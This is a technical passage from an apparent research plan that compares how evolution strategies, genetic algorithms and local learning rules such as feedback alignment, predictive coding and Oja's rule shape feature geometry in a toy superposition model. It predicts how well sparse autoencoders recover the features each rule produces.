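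Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) demonstrated the preference for robust weights on a simulated walking robot in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*. They used an evolution strategy, a genetic algorithm and TRPO, a gradient-based reinforcement-learning method, to train controllers with about 167,000 weights to similar scores, then perturbed the weights at random. The controllers from the evolution strategy kept significantly more of their performance than those from the other two methods. In two-dimensional examples, the effect depended on σ. On a peak with a hole in the middle, a large σ centred the search on the hole, where the score was lowest but the average over the surrounding ring was highest. With a small σ, the search stopped at the edge of the hole, as ordinary gradient following did.

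A reply, *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020), argues that such effects fade in high-dimensional problems. This is easy to check at 544 parameters by running the evolution arm with the same α at two values of σ, such as 0.02 and 0.05.

### Random error and cost

The estimate is noisy because P random directions cover a 544-dimensional space poorly. Suppose the loss is a straight slope with gradient g. One pair then contributes (ε·g)ε, which equals g on average but has a mean squared length of (d + 2)‖g‖². Its mean squared error is therefore (d + 1)‖g‖², and averaging over P independent pairs gives

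squared relative error = (d + 1)/P

With 545 pairs, the error is as large as the gradient. The cosine between the estimate and the gradient is about 1/√(1 + (d + 1)/P).

A step of the evolution strategy takes 2P forward passes, compared with the equivalent of about three for a step of backpropagation, since a backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass.

| Pairs | Squared relative error | Cosine with the gradient | Cost relative to backpropagation |
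|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 68 | 0.12 | 5 |
| 32 | 17 | 0.24 | 21 |
| 256 | 2.1 | 0.57 | 171 |
| 545 | 1.0 | 0.71 | 363 |
| 5,450 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 3,633 |

The network is small enough that a factor of 171 is manageable. A run of 30,000 steps with 256 pairs needs about 1.6 × 10¹³ arithmetic operations, which takes minutes on one graphics card.

On a straight slope, 512 unpaired perturbations with the mean score subtracted would give half the squared error of 256 pairs, for the same number of evaluations. But curvature also makes unpaired scores vary. Dailey and colleagues give the variance of the scores as σ²‖g‖² + (σ⁴/2) tr(H²), plus any noise in the evaluation. Near a minimum, the gradient is small and the curvature term dominates, but taking the difference within a pair cancels that term.

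Evolution strategies can train a network even when the gradient estimate is poor. Zhang and colleagues used them to train a network with 3.3 million weights to classify handwritten digits. With 10,000 perturbed networks per step, the estimate had a correlation of only 3.9% with the exact gradient, yet accuracy reached 97.0% after 2,000 steps, against 98.7% for ordinary training. They needed about 274,000 networks to raise the correlation to 20%. The error formula reproduces both correlations if the networks came in mirrored pairs, but Zhang and colleagues do not say whether they did.

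To avoid running such populations for long, they added random noise to exact gradients until the noisy gradients correlated with the exact ones as closely as the evolution strategy's estimates did. At a correlation of 3.9%, the learning curve was almost identical to the evolution strategy's, down to individual fluctuations. At a correlation of 20%, the noisy gradients reached 98.99% after 40,000 steps, compared with 99.11% for exact gradients.

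The toy model needs only 23 pairs for a correlation of 20%, so 256 should be plenty for learning the task. Zhang and colleagues' substitute is also worth using as a control. In this control, a small group of networks is trained on the exact gradient, scaled to length 1, plus random noise with variance 1/P in each parameter. This reproduces the random error of the evolution strategy without the smoothing. If these networks and those trained with the evolution strategy differ from the backpropagation networks in the same way, the noise is responsible.

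### Large models and small populations

Qiu and colleagues used just 30 perturbed networks per step to train models with billions of weights. They left out mirrored pairs and the Adam optimiser to test the basic algorithm. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, a model with 7 billion weights reached 66.8% accuracy, compared with 57.5% for their best reinforcement-learning baseline.

By the error formula, such an estimate is almost entirely noise. According to Dailey and colleagues, a step moves at most α along the gradient but about 15,000α in irrelevant directions. In their analysis, the noise lowers the expected gain per step by only (α²/2N) tr H, where N is the number of perturbed networks and tr H is the total curvature. The reduction therefore depends on the total curvature rather than the number of weights, and most directions in a large pretrained model are nearly flat. On a Sudoku task,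 the gain per step stopped growing at about 30 perturbed networks.

They also found that training can make progress even when every perturbed network does worse than the current one. The perturbations all have nearly the same length, so curvature worsens their scores by a similar amount and the ranking still reflects the slope. Poor scores among the perturbed networks are therefore not a reason to reject a value of σ.

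Moving so far in irrelevant directions leaves a mark on the weights. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight model on four tasks, with an evolution strategy and with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method that relies on gradients. Accuracy was similar:

| Task | Before training | GRPO | Evolution strategy, 300 steps | Evolution strategy, 100 steps |
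|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5% | 74.5% | 78.6% | 75.1% |
| Mathematics | 61.8% | 68.8% | 74.0% | 72.4% |
| Chemistry | 63.4% | 74.9% | 76.5% | 68.1% |
| Reading comprehension | 83.7% | 86.6% | 88.1% | 87.2% |

However, the two methods changed the weights very differently. When the model learned the four tasks in sequence, the evolution strategy moved the weights 87 to 107 times as far from their starting point as GRPO did. It changed nearly all of them, whereas GRPO left about 88% almost unchanged. The two methods' total changes to the weights were nearly orthogonal, with cosines between 0.0001 and 0.0003. Models on the straight line between the two solutions still performed about as well as the endpoints, so no barrier of high loss separated the solutions.

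Hoy and colleagues explain all this as a random walk. In a direction that doesn't affect the score, each step adds a random amount with variance α²/N. Nothing pulls the weights back, so after T steps the expected squared distance over d such directions is

α²Td/N

Gradient descent doesn't move in those directions. The law has no free parameters, and for the first task it predicts a distance of 86.8, compared with a measured distance of 87.3. In longer runs on two models, the fitted rate of growth in squared distance was within 4% of the prediction. The exceptions were the scaling weights of the normalisation layers, whose drift mostly levelled off, as expected in directions where curvature pulls the weights back.

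A straight path with low loss connected the two methods' solutions, possibly because both methods began from the same pretrained model. This result does not carry over to the toy experiment, where networks that start from different random weights can end up with rotated versions of the same arrangement. Averaging two of those would generally give a bad network.

The drift can erode skills the model already had. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on Countdown and tracked its accuracy on an unrelated test of common sense. Under the evolution strategy, Countdown accuracy had nearly peaked after about 200 steps, but common-sense accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its best value, while it stayed stable under GRPO. After 500 steps, the evolution strategy had moved the weights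 about a thousand times as far as GRPO had.

Later work by Hoy and colleagues supports part of this. Their model forgot earlier tasks when it trained for 300 steps on each, but with 100 steps it retained them about as well as under GRPO. Its score on a general knowledge test still fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, while its score on an instruction-following test rose by 2.2 points. Forgetting thus seems to depend heavily on how long training continues after the task is learned, which fits a drift that grows with T.

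### What the random walk predicts for coherence

Most directions in the toy model's parameter space affect the loss, so the law can't apply to all 544 parameters. But it should apply to the 64 directions that correspond to replacing W by AW and U by UA⁻¹, which leaves every output unchanged. The exact gradient has no component along these directions for any batch, but the evolution strategy adds noise along them at every step.

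Suppose the network is balanced, with 32 directions of length 1 spread evenly over 8 dimensions, so that WWᵀ and UᵀU both equal 4I. A small change A = I + E moves W and U by a squared distance of 4‖E‖² each, or 8‖E‖² in total. If the random walk has variance v in each parameter direction, each entry of E has variance v/8. For perpendicular feature directions a and b, the cosine changes by aᵀ(E + Eᵀ)b, which has a standard deviation of √v/2.

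For pairs, P takes the place of N in the law. With the suggested schedule, v is the sum of α²/P over all steps, or 0.01² × 30,000/(3P) = 1/P. The typical change in a cosine is then 1/(2√P):

- 0.03 with 256 pairs
- 0.09 with 32 pairs
- 0.18 with 8 pairs

For comparison, the largest cosine between any two of 32 directions in 8 dimensions (their coherence) is at least 0.31, however they are arranged. An evolution arm with 256 pairs should have almost the same coherence as the backpropagation arm, while one with 8 pairs could differ visibly even if it reached the same loss. Random changes will mostly raise the coherence, because evenly spread directions have little room to move further apart.

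Smoothing counteracts the drift because it favours the balanced factorisation. Its effect grows with σ², whereas the drift depends on α, T and P but not on σ, so varying P and σ separately can distinguish the two. The standard factorisation can also distinguish them, because the drift should reduce recovery from Wx but not from W*x. In a tied network, the only loss-preserving directions of this kind are the 28 rotations, which don't affect the autoencoder's best score, so this source of coherence disappears.

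These are first-order estimates that nobody appears to have tested on a toy model of superposition, but they suggest using a large population even though a smaller one would learn the task. Drift also accumulates after the loss stops falling, which is another reason to compare arms at matched loss as well as at the end of training.

### Genetic algorithms and adaptive methods

"Evolution" also covers methods that do not simply estimate a gradient. A genetic algorithm keeps only the best few networks of each generation and fills the next with mutated copies of them. It takes no weighted average over the population, so it does not average out the random part of a successful mutation. In the walking-robot experiment of Lehman and colleagues, the evolution strategy produced the most robust controllers of the three methods, followed by TRPO, a gradient method, and then the genetic algorithm. Because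 the two evolutionary methods differed from TRPO in opposite directions, an experiment should not pool them in one arm.

*Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* compared a genetic algorithm with gradient descent on a task in which both learned broad categories before narrow ones, and on a control task in which networks had to balance a pole on a moving cart. Both methods achieved a perfect score in all 50 test episodes of the control task. On 10,000 random combinations of position, speed and angle, the two networks agreed on whether to push left or right more often than chance, but their distributions of force differed significantly. They differed at least partly in states where training had not constrained their behavior. An episode ended once the pole tilted by more than 0.2 radians, but the random angles ranged from −1 to 1, so about 80% of them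 could never occur during successful balancing.

The same could happen to the hidden geometry of an untied toy model. On the category task, that genetic algorithm ran for 4,000 generations with mutations of standard deviation 0.01 in every weight. Selection has almost no effect in a direction that preserves the loss, so the surviving lineage would accumulate a variance of 4,000 × 0.01² = 0.4 there. By the calculation above, cosines would shift by about 0.3, ten times as much as in an evolution strategy with 256 pairs.

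Covariance-adapting methods, the best known being CMA-ES, learn the shape of the perturbation distribution during training. They make larger changes in directions where the loss is less sensitive, much as a second-order optimiser rescales the gradient. For 544 parameters, the covariance matrix has a manageable 148,240 distinct entries. Qiu and colleagues cite earlier work that applied CMA-ES to as many as 1,600 adapter weights in a language model. But wide perturbations along flat directions would probably increase the drift, and the adaptation adds several settings to tune.

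The plain evolution strategy should be the main evolution arm, because it is the method now used on large models and we can predict how it will differ from backpropagation. A genetic algorithm is worth adding as a separate arm if it can reach a comparable loss, since its solutions are more likely to differ from gradient descent's. CMA-ES can be added later, once the simpler methods have shown a difference that needs explaining.

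## Training with local rules

A local rule needs a substitute for the encoder's gradient, which depends on errors and weights at the output. Some local rules, such as feedback alignment, send an error signal back to the hidden units by another route. Most of these approach the gradient under known conditions, so the networks they train should resemble those trained by backpropagation. Other rules, such as Oja's, train the encoder only on correlations in the input. On the running example, the resulting encoder is little more than a random projection.

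Since the decoder's gradient is already local, almost every local arm can train the decoder with

ΔU = −ηδhᵀ and Δb = −ηδ

where η is the learning rate. This is the delta rule, which changes a connection in proportion to its input and the error at its output. The rules below differ mainly in how they change W.

### Why every arm needs untied weights

Backpropagation sends output errors back through Uᵀ, so each hidden unit needs a copy of its outgoing weights. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016), in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, call this the weight transport problem, a name from earlier work. No known mechanism in the brain could carry information about those weights back quickly enough, and several local rules are designed to work without it.

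In a tied network, the problem doesn't arise because the decoder is assumed to be Wᵀ. The signal Uᵀδ then equals Wδ, which a hidden unit can compute with its own incoming weights. *Deep Learning With Asymmetric Connections and Hebbian Updates* describes an early proposal for keeping forward and feedback weights equal by starting the separate connections at the same values and applying the same changes to both. The resulting method was equivalent to backpropagation and still had the symmetric weights it was meant to avoid.

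The comparison with local rules should therefore use untied weights in every arm. The weights can still start at U = Wᵀ, because none of the local rules relies on that equality later.

### Feedback alignment

Lillicrap and colleagues replaced Uᵀ with a fixed random matrix B, which has 8 rows and 32 columns in the running example:

ΔW = −ηBδxᵀ

Hidden unit j receives one number, the j-th entry of Bδ, and each of its incoming connections multiplies that number by its own input. A small step lowers the loss on an input if Bδ lies within 90 degrees of Uᵀδ, that is, if δᵀUBδ is positive.

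A random B need not satisfy this condition at first, but training brings it about. The updates carry information about B into W. The decoder's updates are proportional to δhᵀ = δxᵀWᵀ, so they carry that information into U, which comes to resemble Bᵀ. In a linear test network, Lillicrap and colleagues found that the angle between the two error signals started near 90 degrees and soon shrank, though it never reached zero. The loss fell as quickly as with backpropagation.

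Adding up the updates shows what this does to the feature directions. If M_s is the average of δxᵀ over the batch at step s, then after t steps

W(t) = W(0) − ηB(M_1 + … + M_t)

*Align, then memorise* (Refinetti, d'Ascoli and colleagues, 2020) derives the same formula for linear networks that start from zero. The formula also holds for the toy model because the model's hidden layer is linear. Every change to a feature direction is therefore a weighted sum of the columns of B.

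Those columns span all 8 dimensions, so the formula doesn't rule out any W, but B determines the directions in which the features first grow. Suppose the weights start near zero and the biases have settled at the feature mean of 0.025. The average of δxᵀ is then −2 × 0.01604 times the identity matrix, so the average update to W is 0.032ηB. Each feature direction grows along its own column of B, and the decoder grows to match. The network begins with 32 random directions, whose root-mean-square cosine is 1/√8, or about 0.35.

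A proof for linear networks shows how far training can move from this start. In *How and When Random Feedback Works*, Garg and Vempala (2021) proved that when the hidden layer is too narrow for a perfect solution, feedback alignment stops at the best fit within a random subspace that depends on B. In a linear version of the running example, the target map is the identity and that subspace is spanned by the rows of B, so the final encoder is B multiplied by some invertible 8-by-8 matrix. The loss is 0.385, the lowest any linear network can reach, because all 8-dimensional subspaces are equally good when the features have equal variance.

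The random subspace hurts feedback alignment when some directions matter more than others. In one of Garg and Vempala's theorems, half of the target's squared strength lies in as many directions as there are hidden units. Gradient descent leaves an error of 0.5, while feedback alignment leaves at least 0.74 with 99% probability. Another theorem, for a single hidden unit, shows that a similar loss doesn't guarantee a similar representation. With 10,000 inputs and one direction twice as strong as the rest, feedback alignment's error is at most 0.08% higher than gradient descent's, yet the cosine between the two encoders is at most 0.08. Garg and Vempala note that this mismatch occurs only when even the best solution has a large error.

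The ReLU makes the toy model harder to analyse, because some arrangements of 32 directions give a lower loss than others. If M is the average of δxᵀ over all inputs, gradient descent stops changing the encoder W when UᵀM = 0, but feedback alignment stops when BM = 0. The two conditions are equivalent if Uᵀ is an invertible matrix times B. Otherwise, feedback alignment can stop where changing W would still lower the loss.

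B appears to influence nonlinear networks too. Refinetti and colleagues trained four-layer image classifiers from different starting weights. Classifiers with the same feedback matrices ended with weights whose cosine similarity was between 0.5 and 1, compared with at most 0.01 for backpropagation. Each network in the feedback alignment arm therefore needs its own B, or they will not be independent samples. Training a few additional networks with one shared B would show how much of the final geometry comes from it.

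The running example should be a favourable case for alignment. Refinetti and colleagues found that alignment works best when the errors at different outputs are uncorrelated and have similar variances, as they do when features are independent and equally important. They also found that small networks with ReLU hidden units could fail if B had the wrong signs, but a linear hidden unit can avoid this by reversing the signs of its incoming and outgoing weights. *Convergence and Alignment of Gradient Descent with Random Backpropagation Weights* (2021) reports that two-layer networks aligned with their feedback weights only under regularisation. According to Garg and Vempala, that result concerns networks with far more hidden units than training examples, whereas the running example has a bottleneck of 8 units and unlimited data.

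This arm should use plain steps without Adam, because Adam rescales each entry of the update separately and the sum above would no longer hold. It should therefore be compared with the plain gradient descent group.

### Kolen-Pollack learning

The feedback weights can also learn. The Kolen-Pollack rule gives B the same updates as the decoder, transposed, and shrinks all the weights slightly at each step:

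ΔW = −ηBδxᵀ − ρW

ΔU = −ηδhᵀ − ρU

ΔB = −ηhδᵀ − ρB

The update to the feedback connection from output i to hidden unit j uses only δ_i and h_j. Since B and Uᵀ receive the same change apart from the decay, the difference between them is multiplied by 1 − ρ at each step. Once the difference has vanished, the rule is gradient descent with weight decay.

*Deep Learning without Weight Transport* (Akrout et al., 2019) tested the rule on ImageNet, a large image classification benchmark. A 50-layer network trained with the rule had an error rate of 23.9%, compared with 22.9% for backpropagation and 98.9% for feedback alignment. The angle between the rule's error signals and backpropagation's fell almost to zero within 20 passes through the data, while under feedback alignment it stayed above 80 degrees in most layers.

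*Two Routes to Scalable Credit Assignment without Weight Symmetry* (2020) objects that requiring two separate connections to make identical changes is as biologically implausible as requiring identical weights. This objection matters for theories of the brain, but much less for this experiment, which is about what happens to W.

With a decay of ρ = 0.0001, the mismatch between B and Uᵀ falls to 5% of its initial size after 30,000 steps. But the decay also affects W. At a learning rate of 0.1, it is equivalent to adding 0.0005(‖W‖² + ‖U‖²) to the loss. If the 32 feature directions and the 32 rows of U all have length 1, this penalty is about 0.03, a quarter of the loss expected from a trained network. A larger ρ would align the weights sooner but distort the solution more. A compromise is to start with strong decay and switch it off once B matches Uᵀ, since identical updates then keep them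 equal.

Decay on U and B alone would be enough for alignment, but training could then avoid the penalty by shrinking U and enlarging W. Decaying W as well prevents this and makes the imbalance WWᵀ − UᵀU shrink towards zero. A matching group of backpropagation networks needs the same decay schedule.

### Predictive coding and equilibrium propagation

Predictive coding changes the hidden activity before it changes the weights. During training, the experimenter fixes the input and the target output, both equal to x here, and lets the hidden activity z move away from Wx to minimise an energy:

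F = ½‖z − Wx‖² + (β/2)‖x − ReLU(Uz + b)‖²

The standard version has β = 1. Let e be the output error x − x′ calculated from z, with zeros for outputs that are off. The hidden activity settles where

z = Wx + βUᵀe

and the weights then change by

ΔW = η(z − Wx)xᵀ

ΔU = ηβezᵀ

In standard predictive coding, each weight update uses the activity at one end of the connection and the error at the other. The method has no separate backward pass, but its settling process sends output errors through Uᵀ. It therefore still needs symmetric feedback weights and does not solve the weight transport problem.

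Substituting z into the first update gives ΔW = ηβUᵀexᵀ. This has the same form as the gradient, except that e comes from the settled activity. *A Theoretical Framework for Inference and Learning in Predictive Coding Networks* (2022) likewise describes the update as backpropagation through the equilibrium values. When β is small, z stays close to Wx and the update approaches the gradient, up to a constant factor. The survey *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) cites a proof of the equivalence in essentially this limit.

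At β = 1 the difference can be large. *Only Strict Saddles in the Energy Landscape of Predictive Coding Networks?* (Innocenti, Singh and colleagues, 2024) showed that, for linear networks, predictive coding minimises a squared error weighted by the inverse of I + UUᵀ. If the running example has 32 decoder rows of length 1, spread evenly over the hidden space, UUᵀ equals 4 in eight output directions and zero in the other 24, so errors in those eight directions count a fifth as much as the rest. *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks* (Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz, 2026) proved that, for suitably scaled linear networks, the gap between the two gradients shrinks in proportion to 1/width. A hidden layer with 8 units is too narrow for us to rely on that result.

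Predictive coding should also change how an untied network divides its work between the two layers. Write ε for z − Wx, which equals Uᵀe when β = 1. With very small steps, the updates give

d(WWᵀ − UᵀU)/dt = −2E[εεᵀ]

The exact gradient keeps this difference constant, but predictive coding makes the decoder grow relative to the encoder as long as the hidden activity has to move, because with a smaller W and a larger U, z can correct the output by moving less. If ε has a mean squared length of 0.005, then over 30,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, the total squared length of U grows by 30 relative to that of W. That is nearly as much as the total for 32 feature directions of length 1. The feature directions should therefore be shorter than under backpropagation, and perhaps stretched, since the growth need not be equal in all directions. If so, the standard factorisation W* should remove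 much of the difference from backpropagation. There seem to be no published tests of this prediction.

The number of settling steps also matters. A single step of size γ from z = Wx gives z − Wx = γUᵀe, where e still has its feedforward value. The encoder's update is then exactly proportional to the gradient, so this arm would largely repeat the backpropagation arm. Casnici, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026) note in *Accelerated Predictive Coding Networks via Direct Kolen–Pollack Feedback Alignment* that errors travel back at most one layer per step, so deep networks need at least as many steps as layers. For the toy model, about 50 steps of size 0.2 should bring z close to equilibrium, unless U becomes much larger than assumed above.

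Equilibrium propagation compares two settled states. The network first settles with only the input fixed, then again while the output error nudges it slightly. In the version of Liu and Chen (2025), in *Toward Practical Equilibrium Propagation*, each weight changes in proportion to the activity on its input side and the shift in activity on its output side:

ΔW = η(h^β − h⁰)xᵀ

They keep the output layer outside the recurrent part of the network. With one hidden layer, the hidden activity is then h⁰ = Wx without nudging and h^β = Wx + βUᵀe with it, the same equation as for predictive coding. Dividing the shift h^β − h⁰ by β and letting β go to zero gives the gradient. *Backpropagation at the Infinitesimal Inference Limit of Energy-Based Models* (2022) uses this limit to explain how all these methods relate to backpropagation. Nudging once with β and once with −β reduces the bias that remains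 when β is finite.

In the more common form of equilibrium propagation, the output also feeds back to the hidden layer during the first phase. The hidden activity is then no longer Wx, so the sparse autoencoder would receive a different signal than in the other arms. Liu and Chen's form avoids this.

For this experiment, Kolen-Pollack learning, equilibrium propagation and predictive coding with a small β are mostly different ways to compute the same gradient, so one of them is enough to check that the pipeline gives the same recovery for the same effective rule. Feedback alignment and predictive coding with β = 1 are more informative because they can lead to different networks.

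### Oja's rule on the running example

Plain Hebbian learning, ΔW = ηhxᵀ, makes the weights grow without limit. Oja's subspace rule adds a decay term that keeps them finite:

ΔW = η(hxᵀ − hhᵀW)

For the connection from input k to hidden unit j, the change is ηh_j(x_k − Σ_l h_l W_lk). The sum runs over all hidden units, so the change depends on the weights of other connections. Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch (2026), in *Guiding Sparse Neural Networks with Neurobiological Principles to Elicit Biologically Plausible Representations*, use this rule for hidden layers and interpret the sum as competition between neurons that share an input. A strictly local version keeps only unit j's own term, h_jW_jk. Without the other terms, the units can all learn the same thing, and if one feature has the largest variance, all eight hidden units converge on it.

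The bracket in the update for one connection is the error of a linear reconstruction, x − Wᵀh, so Oja's rule is the decoder's half of the gradient for a tied linear autoencoder. It doesn't depend on the ReLU, the biases or the network's actual output. On average it depends only on the covariance of the inputs, which can be the same for sparse and dense inputs. Superposition reduces the loss only when the inputs are sparse and the model has a nonlinearity, so Oja's rule can't specifically favor it.

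**Equal variances.** Subtract the mean from each feature, so that the covariance is 0.01604 times the identity matrix. The average update becomes

ΔW = 0.01604η(I − WWᵀ)W

This multiplies W from the left by an 8-by-8 matrix, which can't change the subspace that the rows of W span. It only makes the rows orthogonal and gives them length 1. The average update therefore preserves the random subspace of the starting weights. Sampling noise can change the subspace, but not in any particular direction.

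The result is a random projection. The eight rows have a total squared length of 8, so the 32 columns have a mean squared length of 8/32 = 0.25. The squared entries of WᵀW also sum to 8. The diagonal contributes about 32 × 0.25² = 2, leaving 6 for the 992 other entries, which have a root mean square of 0.078. Dividing this by the mean squared length of 0.25 gives a root-mean-square cosine of about 0.31 between columns.

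No arrangement of 32 directions in 8 dimensions can have a lower root-mean-square cosine, so this average can make Oja's rule look as good as any other. The largest cosine is more informative, because in a random projection of this size at least one pair of features usually has a cosine above 0.8 in absolute value. If that cosine is positive, one latent could easily represent both features. Column lengths also vary by chance, and about two of the 32 columns will have a squared length below 0.1, the threshold for counting a feature as represented.

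The loss can be misleading too. The best affine readout from any 8-dimensional subspace has a loss of 0.385. Adding a ReLU lowers this loss by setting negative outputs to zero, which brings them closer to their targets because features are never negative. A well-trained readout will therefore have a loss below 0.385, which can look like evidence of superposition even though the encoder has learned nothing about the features.

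If the features have unequal variances, Oja's rule keeps the eight features with the largest variances. Their directions become orthogonal and have length 1, while the other 24 shrink to zero, so there is no superposition. An autoencoder could recover all eight of these features, but they are only a quarter of the total.

Training can take a long time to reach this end point. Suppose each feature is active 10% less often than the one before. The eighth and ninth variances are then 0.0078 and 0.0071, and the ninth feature's share in the encoder falls by a factor of e about every 1,300/η steps, or 13,000 steps at a learning rate of η = 0.1. If training stops too early, the network will still represent parts of more than eight features and may appear to be in superposition.

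Without centring, the rule learns from the raw second moments, which are 0.016 in most directions but 0.036 in the direction where all features increase together. The encoder learns this mean direction first and uses one of its eight dimensions for the sum of all the features. The remaining seven are random, as before. All feature directions therefore share a component, which raises their average cosine from about 0 to 0.10.

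Li and Choa (2026), in *A Backpropagation-Free Feedback-Hebbian Network for Continual Learning Dynamics*, centre their Hebbian term with running averages so that persistently active units don't dominate learning. In the toy model, the mean is known exactly, so the experimenter can subtract 0.025 from each input while training the encoder. Li and Choa's rule also includes Oja-style decay and a delta-rule term for layers with targets, much like the combination proposed here.

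Even a well-trained readout can't restore information that the encoder has dropped. Inoue and colleagues found that their rule classified images slightly less accurately than backpropagation in networks with one hidden layer, and a small gap remained even when backpropagation trained the output layer. They attribute the remaining gap to the hidden layer, because Hebbian learning cannot strengthen connections at the edges of digits, where the classes differ most.

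### Anti-Hebbian and forward-forward learning

Reversing the sign of the Hebbian term gives anti-Hebbian learning, which weakens connections between units that are active together. Anti-Hebbian learning alone shrinks every feature direction in W to zero. Cao and colleagues avoided this by combining it with an error-driven term. They also mention independent component analysis, which adds the inverse transpose of the weight matrix, but an 8-by-32 matrix has no inverse.

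A more useful variant applies the anti-Hebbian rule to connections between hidden units, which makes their activities uncorrelated. With centred features of equal variance, the covariance of h is 0.01604WWᵀ. If the units are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the rows of W must be orthogonal and equal in length. Such a W is the same kind of random projection that Oja's rule produces, so the variant doesn't need a separate arm.

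Forward-forward learning is a poor fit for this task. It trains each layer to have high "goodness", the sum of its squared activities, on real data and low goodness on artificial negative data. For classification, the usual method tests each possible label and chooses the one with the highest goodness. A reconstruction task has no labels to test, and goodness depends only on the length of h, not on which feature is active. Shuffling each feature's values across inputs would be a natural way to make the negative data, but these features are already independent, so the shuffled data would have the same distribution as the real data and there would be nothing to learn. Any other choice would make the result depend on how the experimenter designed the negative data.

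### Same error, different representations

The rules of Cao and colleagues form a continuous space with two parameters. The first, γ, sets the strength of feedback from the output to the hidden layer. The second sets the strength of a Hebbian term in the encoder's update, with negative values making it anti-Hebbian. If y is the target and y′ the output, the error-driven parts of the updates are

ΔW = ηUᵀ(y − y′)xᵀ

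ΔU = η[(y − y′)hᵀ + γ(yyᵀ − y′y′ᵀ)U]

With no Hebbian term, γ near 0 gives gradient descent, γ = 1 gives contrastive Hebbian learning, and γ = −1 gives a variant of predictive coding. The formula for the encoder doesn't contain γ, but feedback changes the decoder's update, which then affects the encoder through Uᵀ.

In their task of linking objects to properties, each object had its own input unit, so the inputs contained no information about which objects were alike. If objects' hidden-layer representations were similar in ways that reflected the hierarchy of plants and animals, that similarity had to come from the targets.

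Every value of γ that Cao and colleagues illustrate brought the error to zero. Negative feedback emphasised the broad distinction between plants and animals, while positive feedback emphasised finer distinctions, such as that between oak and pine. A strong Hebbian term removed the hierarchy from the hidden layer and made learning especially fast. With a strong anti-Hebbian term, the network learned only the broad categories in the same training time.

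These differences affected how the networks generalized. Cao and colleagues taught them a new property of one object, training only the connections from the hidden layer to a new output. In networks first trained by gradient descent, the property spread to other objects according to the hierarchy. In those first trained with γ = 1 and a slight anti-Hebbian term, it didn't, because they had learned opposing activity patterns for closely related objects such as oak and pine.

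In these networks, both error-driven updates become zero once y′ equals y. The toy model can't reach zero error, so the feedback term can keep acting until the end of training.

The two-parameter space also suggests training a small set of networks with the gradient plus κ times Oja's update, where κ is a constant that ranges from zero to a value at which Oja's term dominates. A steady change in recovery with κ would be stronger evidence that the learning rule is the cause than a difference between two separately tuned arms.

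### Comparing each update with the gradient

Every arm should record how closely its updates follow the true gradient. For the encoder, the measure is

cosine = −⟨ΔW, G⟩ / (‖ΔW‖‖G‖)

where G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W, ⟨ΔW, G⟩ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries, and each norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A value of 1 means that the update points straight down the gradient, and a negative value means that it raises the loss to first order. Refinetti and colleagues measured alignment with a similar cosine, and *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites* compared the hidden-layer updates of a local rule with those of backpropagation by the angle between them.

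The experimenter computes the gradient G by backpropagation on a large fixed sample, such as 100,000 inputs, and uses G only for measurement. ΔW should be the local rule's weight update on an ordinary training batch, before any optimiser rescales it. About 50 measurements, closely spaced early in training and further apart later, would be enough.

Two unrelated directions in the encoder's 256-dimensional parameter space typically have a cosine of 0.06 in absolute value. Backpropagation's cosine will fall below 1 because each training batch is only a sample. With 256 pairs, the evolution strategy should have a cosine of about 0.57 before batch noise, and feedback alignment should start near zero and rise. Oja's rule may have a high cosine at first, since its linear reconstruction task overlaps with the real one. Later its average update vanishes and the cosine mostly reflects noise, so the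 log should also include the sizes of ΔW and G.

The cosine similarity between the updates and the exact gradient needs to be measured separately for the encoder and decoder. Most of the local-rule experiments train the decoder on its exact gradient, so a combined score could be high even if the encoder's updates were useless.

A high cosine doesn't guarantee the same final network. Refinetti and colleagues point out that strong alignment at the end of training isn't enough if the early updates went in a wrong direction. The gradient also has no component along weight changes that leave the output unaffected, so small, consistent movements in those directions can add up while the cosine stays high. Recording WWᵀ − UᵀU alongside the cosine will show any of these movements that stretch the hidden space, including the decoder growth expected under predictive coding.

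### Predictions for each rule

Feedback alignment, predictive coding with β = 1 and centred Oja learning should be the main local rules in the comparison. The table below lists predictions for the running example, and its last column compares recovery with that of plain gradient descent.

| Rule | Signals that change W | Expected end point | Predicted recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback alignment | Input, and output errors sent through a fixed random B | Directions that B has shaped, with a somewhat higher loss | Between a random projection and gradient descent |
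| Kolen-Pollack | Input, and output errors sent through a learned B | Gradient descent with weight decay | The same, if both use the same decay |
| Predictive coding, β = 1 | Input, and the shift in settled hidden activity | Larger decoder and smaller encoder | Possibly lower from Wx, with a smaller gap from W*x |
| Predictive coding with small β, or equilibrium propagation | Input, and a slight shift in hidden activity | Close to gradient descent | About the same |
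| Oja, centred, equal variances | Input and hidden activity, with competition between units | Random projection | The same as a random projection |
| Oja, centred, unequal variances | As above | The 8 features with the largest variance, at right angles | Nearly all of the 8, but at most a quarter of all 32 |
| Oja, not centred, equal variances | As above | The mean direction and 7 random dimensions | Slightly below a random projection |
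| Anti-Hebbian, on W alone | Input and hidden activity | All directions shrink to zero | None |

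## Training the sparse autoencoders and scoring recovery

After training a network, the experimenter freezes its weights, generates fresh inputs and computes the hidden activity h = Wx. Every network should get the same sequence of inputs, so that only differences in W cause differences in the activations. Training the autoencoder for 30,000 steps with batches of 1,024 uses about 31 million inputs, in which each feature is active about 1.5 million times. In a separate set of 100,000 inputs for scoring, each feature is active about 5,000 times, enough to estimate how often a latent detects that feature to within about one percentage point.

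### Scale and offset of the activations

The effect of an L1 penalty depends on the scale of the activations, as the firing threshold calculated earlier shows. At λ = 0.1, a latent misses an isolated feature 5% of the time if the feature's direction has length 1, as backpropagation might produce, and 10% of the time if it has length 0.5, as Oja's rule might produce. More generally, multiplying h and all the latents by c multiplies the squared error by c² but the penalty only by c, so λ must be multiplied by c to keep the same effect.

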